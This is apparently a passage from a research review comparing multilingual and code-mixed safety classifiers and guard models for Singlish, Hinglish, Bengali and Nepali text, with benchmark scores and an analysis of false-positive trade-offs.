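Singapore's government uses a classifier trained mainly on human-written text. In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained it on 26,207 texts, 78% of them comments from Singaporean forums. Three language models labelled the texts, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed. The team chose these models because their labels best matched those of six human annotators.

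An OpenAI embedding model turns each message into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small network turns those numbers into scores for six kinds of harm and an overall verdict. Tan and colleagues trained only the small network, which takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor.

The next table shows F1 scores out of 100. The Singlish and Tamil prompts come from *RabakBench*, and the last two columns show results on general English test sets.

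| Tool | Singlish | Tamil | BeaverTails (English) | OpenAI's set (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 73.7 | 70.5 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | – | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 | 65.4 | 77.1 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 | 51.3 | 74.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 67.0 | 77.5 |

On *RabakBench*, LionGuard 2 leads by 18.5 points in Singlish but scores below some general tools in Tamil and English. The Singlish lead is probably inflated, because the same four people built both LionGuard 2 and the benchmark, using the same categories of harm. On *SGHateCheck*, which shares only one author with LionGuard 2, it scored 98.8 in Singlish, compared with 89.6 for OpenAI's tool.

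A local focus isn't enough by itself. An updated version of the first LionGuard scored only 58.4 on the same Singlish prompts, below every general tool in the table. *LionGuard* (2024) gives examples of slang insults that the original caught and general tools missed, but also of abuse in plainer English that the original missed and some general tools caught.

The source of the training text made a large difference. With the same design, training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English data alone and 81.5 for the two together. In a pilot, a version of Llama Guard 3 that the team trained further on local data scored slightly higher in Singlish than their small network (89.8 against 85.8), but the further training took 16 hours on a specialised processor.

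Machine translation was a poor substitute for local text. When Tan and colleagues added Malay and Tamil translations to Singlish training data, F1 on *RabakBench*'s Tamil prompts fell from 50.9 to 23.1. They suspect the translation model softened abuse or missed its context.

LionGuard 2's short training time would suit Sheng, whose vocabulary changes quickly, although collecting and labelling new messages would take much longer than the training. The developers may also have to retrain and retest the classifier whenever OpenAI changes its embedding model.

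For Hinglish, *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) describes ToxGate, which learns when the scores of existing English and Indian abuse detectors are reliable. In a simulation, the researchers checked the 10% of messages that each system rated most likely to be abusive. The share that was actually abusive rose from 93.0% with a plain classifier to 94.5% with ToxGate. When the systems were trained on one Hinglish dataset and tested on another, the share rose from 84.6% to 88.3%. These gains are small, but a moderation team could get them while keeping its current tools.

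Large local datasets require a lot of human work. *UNITYAI-GUARD* (2025), which covers seven Indian languages, reports that two native speakers per language checked all of its 923,000 items. If both speakers read every item in their language and spent ten seconds on each, the checking would have taken more than 5,000 hours in total.

### Transferring a classifier from other languages

A team without local data can train a classifier in some languages and rely on it to generalise to others. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, used XLM-R, a language model that covers 100 languages. They translated a set of prompts into all 100 and averaged the model's internal representations for each language. An algorithm then sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. From each group, the researchers chose one or two languages with plenty of available text, 13 in all, and trained the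 classifier on translations of an English safety dataset into those languages.

On CSRT, the set of synthetic code-switched attacks, the smaller CREST model had an F1 of 93.2 and the larger one 92.5. PolyGuard scored 90.6, its smallest version 85.4, Llama Guard 3 76.9 and DuoGuard 53.1. If every prompt in the test is harmful, these F1 scores mean that the smaller CREST recognised about 87% of them and PolyGuard about 83%, but the test can't measure how often the tools flag harmless prompts. *BABELSAFE* reported lower CSRT scores for PolyGuard and DuoGuard, so the results also depend on how researchers run the tools.

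On translated tests, transfer from another language worked almost as well as direct training. A version of CREST trained only in Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for a version trained in Assamese. But CREST did worse on text people wrote in a particular cultural setting. On *Cultural Kaleidoscope*, CREST's smaller model scored 69.4 and its larger one 56.8, while DuoGuard, the weakest of these tools on code-switched attacks, scored 76.6. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result shows the limits of machine-translated data.

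Romanized Hindi and Arabic were not tested. CREST's training covers Hindi in Devanagari, but the Bengali results suggest that what a model learns from native script may not carry over to Latin letters.

### Catching more harm by blocking more

A classifier can catch most harmful prompts in a new language by flagging most prompts, including harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard model trained on 1.26 million prompts, most of them generated, in 46 languages. In an early design, the developers translated only harmful prompts. The model then treated unfamiliar scripts as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers then translated harmless prompts too, including some that shared topics and vocabulary with the harmful ones.

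This solved only part of the problem. On seven English test sets, the smaller HaloGuard missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. On the Indian-language prompts in a multilingual test, it missed 5.8% of harmful prompts but flagged 68.5% of harmless ones. The larger version missed 9.3% and flagged 60.7%.

The 4.3% figure is the wrong baseline for the multilingual result because it comes from different prompts. In the English row of the table with the 68.5% figure, the smaller model missed 0.3% of harmful prompts and flagged 22.1% of harmless ones. The averages in that table also match the mix of 17 languages in *PolyGuardPrompts*, where Hindi is the only Indian language, so the "Indic" result is almost certainly for Hindi alone.

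Astroware attributes the false positives to the small share of harmful prompts in its Indic training text (28.7%). But the share was even smaller for its European group (26.7%), where the model flagged only 16.2% of harmless prompts. Poor translations or too few convincing harmless examples could be the cause instead. The Hindi translation instructions also excluded romanized Hinglish, so the model's error rates on it could be quite different.

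False positives matter more when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 500 are harmful. The following table uses invented error rates for three settings of one classifier.

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 1% | 300 | 995 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 400 | 4,975 |
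| Strict | 95% | 20% | 475 | 19,900 |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches 75 more harmful messages and blocks 14,925 more harmless ones, or 199 for each additional harmful message caught. The change is worthwhile only if missing one harmful message is worse than wrongly blocking 199 harmless ones, which might be true for a rare and catastrophic danger but hardly for swearing.

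The share of blocked messages that are really harmful is:

precision = πr ÷ [πr + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of all messages that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Precision in the example falls from 23% at the lenient setting to 7% at the middle one and 2% at the strict one. In a test where half the messages are harmful, precision at the strict setting would be 83%, and F1 would be slightly higher at the strict setting (0.88) than at the middle one (0.86). A developer who chose the threshold by F1 on such a test would therefore pick the strict setting, which blocks a fifth of ordinary users' messages.

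At HaloGuard's rates for Hindi, the same service would catch 471 harmful messages and block about 68,000 harmless ones. Everyday messages are probably easier to recognise as harmless than safety-test prompts, so the service would block fewer of them in practice, but that number would have to be far lower for the service to be usable.

Operators can reduce the harm to ordinary users by sending flagged messages to a second check before blocking them. Suppose a slower classifier reads the 20,375 messages that the strict setting flags, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. The service would then block 428 harmful messages and 995 harmless ones. The lenient setting also blocks 995 harmless messages but catches only 300 harmful ones. The gain would be smaller if both classifiers made the same mistakes.

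### Checking the reply or judging the request first

Checking the model's reply instead of the prompt can help when the model answers a romanized question in English. It can also let through a harmless reply to a harmful request that the model misunderstood. If the reply is in Hinglish, the checker still has to interpret code-mixed text.

Checking only the reply has other drawbacks. The user must wait while the model writes at least part of its answer, and signs of distress may appear only in the user's message. An AI agent could also act on a request before there is a final reply to check. Tan and colleagues use LionGuard 2 on both prompts and replies, so they don't rely on either check alone. There appears to be no direct comparison of prompt checks and reply checks on romanized or mixed text.

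Another option is to have the main model classify each request before it answers. Kabir and colleagues simulated this with the six models in their Bengali test, counting a request as refused whenever the model labelled it harmful or severe. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that models at least partly complied with when using no filter, this self-check, and two external guard models.

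| Filter | Bengali script | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
| The model's own label | 30.2 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| PolyGuard | 19.6 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| IndicGuard | 16.5 | 16.6 | 22.6 |

The self-check lowered compliance by only about 5 points because the models were poor judges. On average, they labelled 47% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bengali script and 63% in romanized form. The external guards helped more, but those in this test also blocked up to 63% of the offensive prompts that deserved an answer, compared with 5–29% for the self-check. Choosing a safer model could matter more than adding a self-check. In Bengali script, Claude Haiku 4.5 with no filter complied less often than any of the other five models with one.

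This test required only a label, without written reasoning. Reasoning might help when a model understands a message but picks the wrong label too quickly, but it is unlikely to help much when the model has misread the words. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20B reasons before it gives a verdict, yet its scores fell substantially on African languages in *UbuntuGuard* and on code-switched attacks in *BABELSAFE*. Reasoning also adds delay and cost to every message, including the harmless majority.

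### Adapting a model or its tokenizer

Developers can also teach the main model to read and write romanized text. Pant and colleagues trained three open models with 2–3 billion parameters on 9,000 instructions with answers in romanized Nepali. They froze the original models and trained only a small set of added parameters, so one processor with 16 GB of memory could handle the training.

Before training, 54–92% of the models' outputs looked like English, depending on the model and the prompt format. Afterwards, almost none did. The average chrF++ score, which measures overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100, rose from 10–14 to 29–31. The score doesn't show how many answers were correct, and good answers can score low if they use different words from the reference.

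Gemma-2-2B's tokenizer split romanized words into the fewest tokens (2.72 per word, compared with 2.94 for Llama-3.2-3B and 3.00 for Qwen2.5-3B), but the model did worst on every measure. The models also differ in size and earlier training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect.

One possible reason for Gemma's result is the size of its token list. Each token needs its own parameters, and these make up 22.6% of Gemma's total, about twice the share in the other two models. Adding romanized words to a tokenizer would lengthen the list further and require training the model on the new tokens. Aswal and Jaiswal's repair of a model's later layers avoids both problems by leaving the tokenizer unchanged.

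The Nepali study did not test safety, and its three models had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests before the experiment. Developers who adapt a model this way should include romanized refusals, along with harmless requests that deserve answers, so that the model doesn't just get better at fulfilling harmful requests. They would also need naturally typed examples.

### Which remedies met real users' writing

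The table shows what kind of text researchers used to test each remedy, which limits how far its results apply to everyday messages.

| Remedy | Text in the main test | Did people write it in this form? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating first (Kara-Isitt and colleagues) | Social media posts in Urdu script, Roman Urdu and mixed text | Yes |
| Training on three written forms (Kabir and colleagues) | Bengali prompts that software romanized or mixed | No |
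| Building a local classifier (Tan and colleagues) | Singaporean comments, chatbot queries generated from them, and public test sets | Partly |
| Transferring across languages (Bansal and Mishra) | Mostly machine translations, and synthetic code-switched attacks | Mostly no |
| Balancing harmful and harmless translations (*HaloGuard 1.0*) | Mostly translated prompts, with some real conversations | Mostly no |
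| Having the model label requests first (Kabir and colleagues) | The same Bengali prompts | No |
| Adapting small models (Pant and colleagues) | Nepali instructions and answers that a program romanized | No |

Even the tests on real posts and comments use text written for an audience, not private requests to a chatbot for help. The maternal health messages that Khullar and colleagues studied would be a more realistic test of whether conversion or extra training helps people who write romanized Hindi or Marathi.
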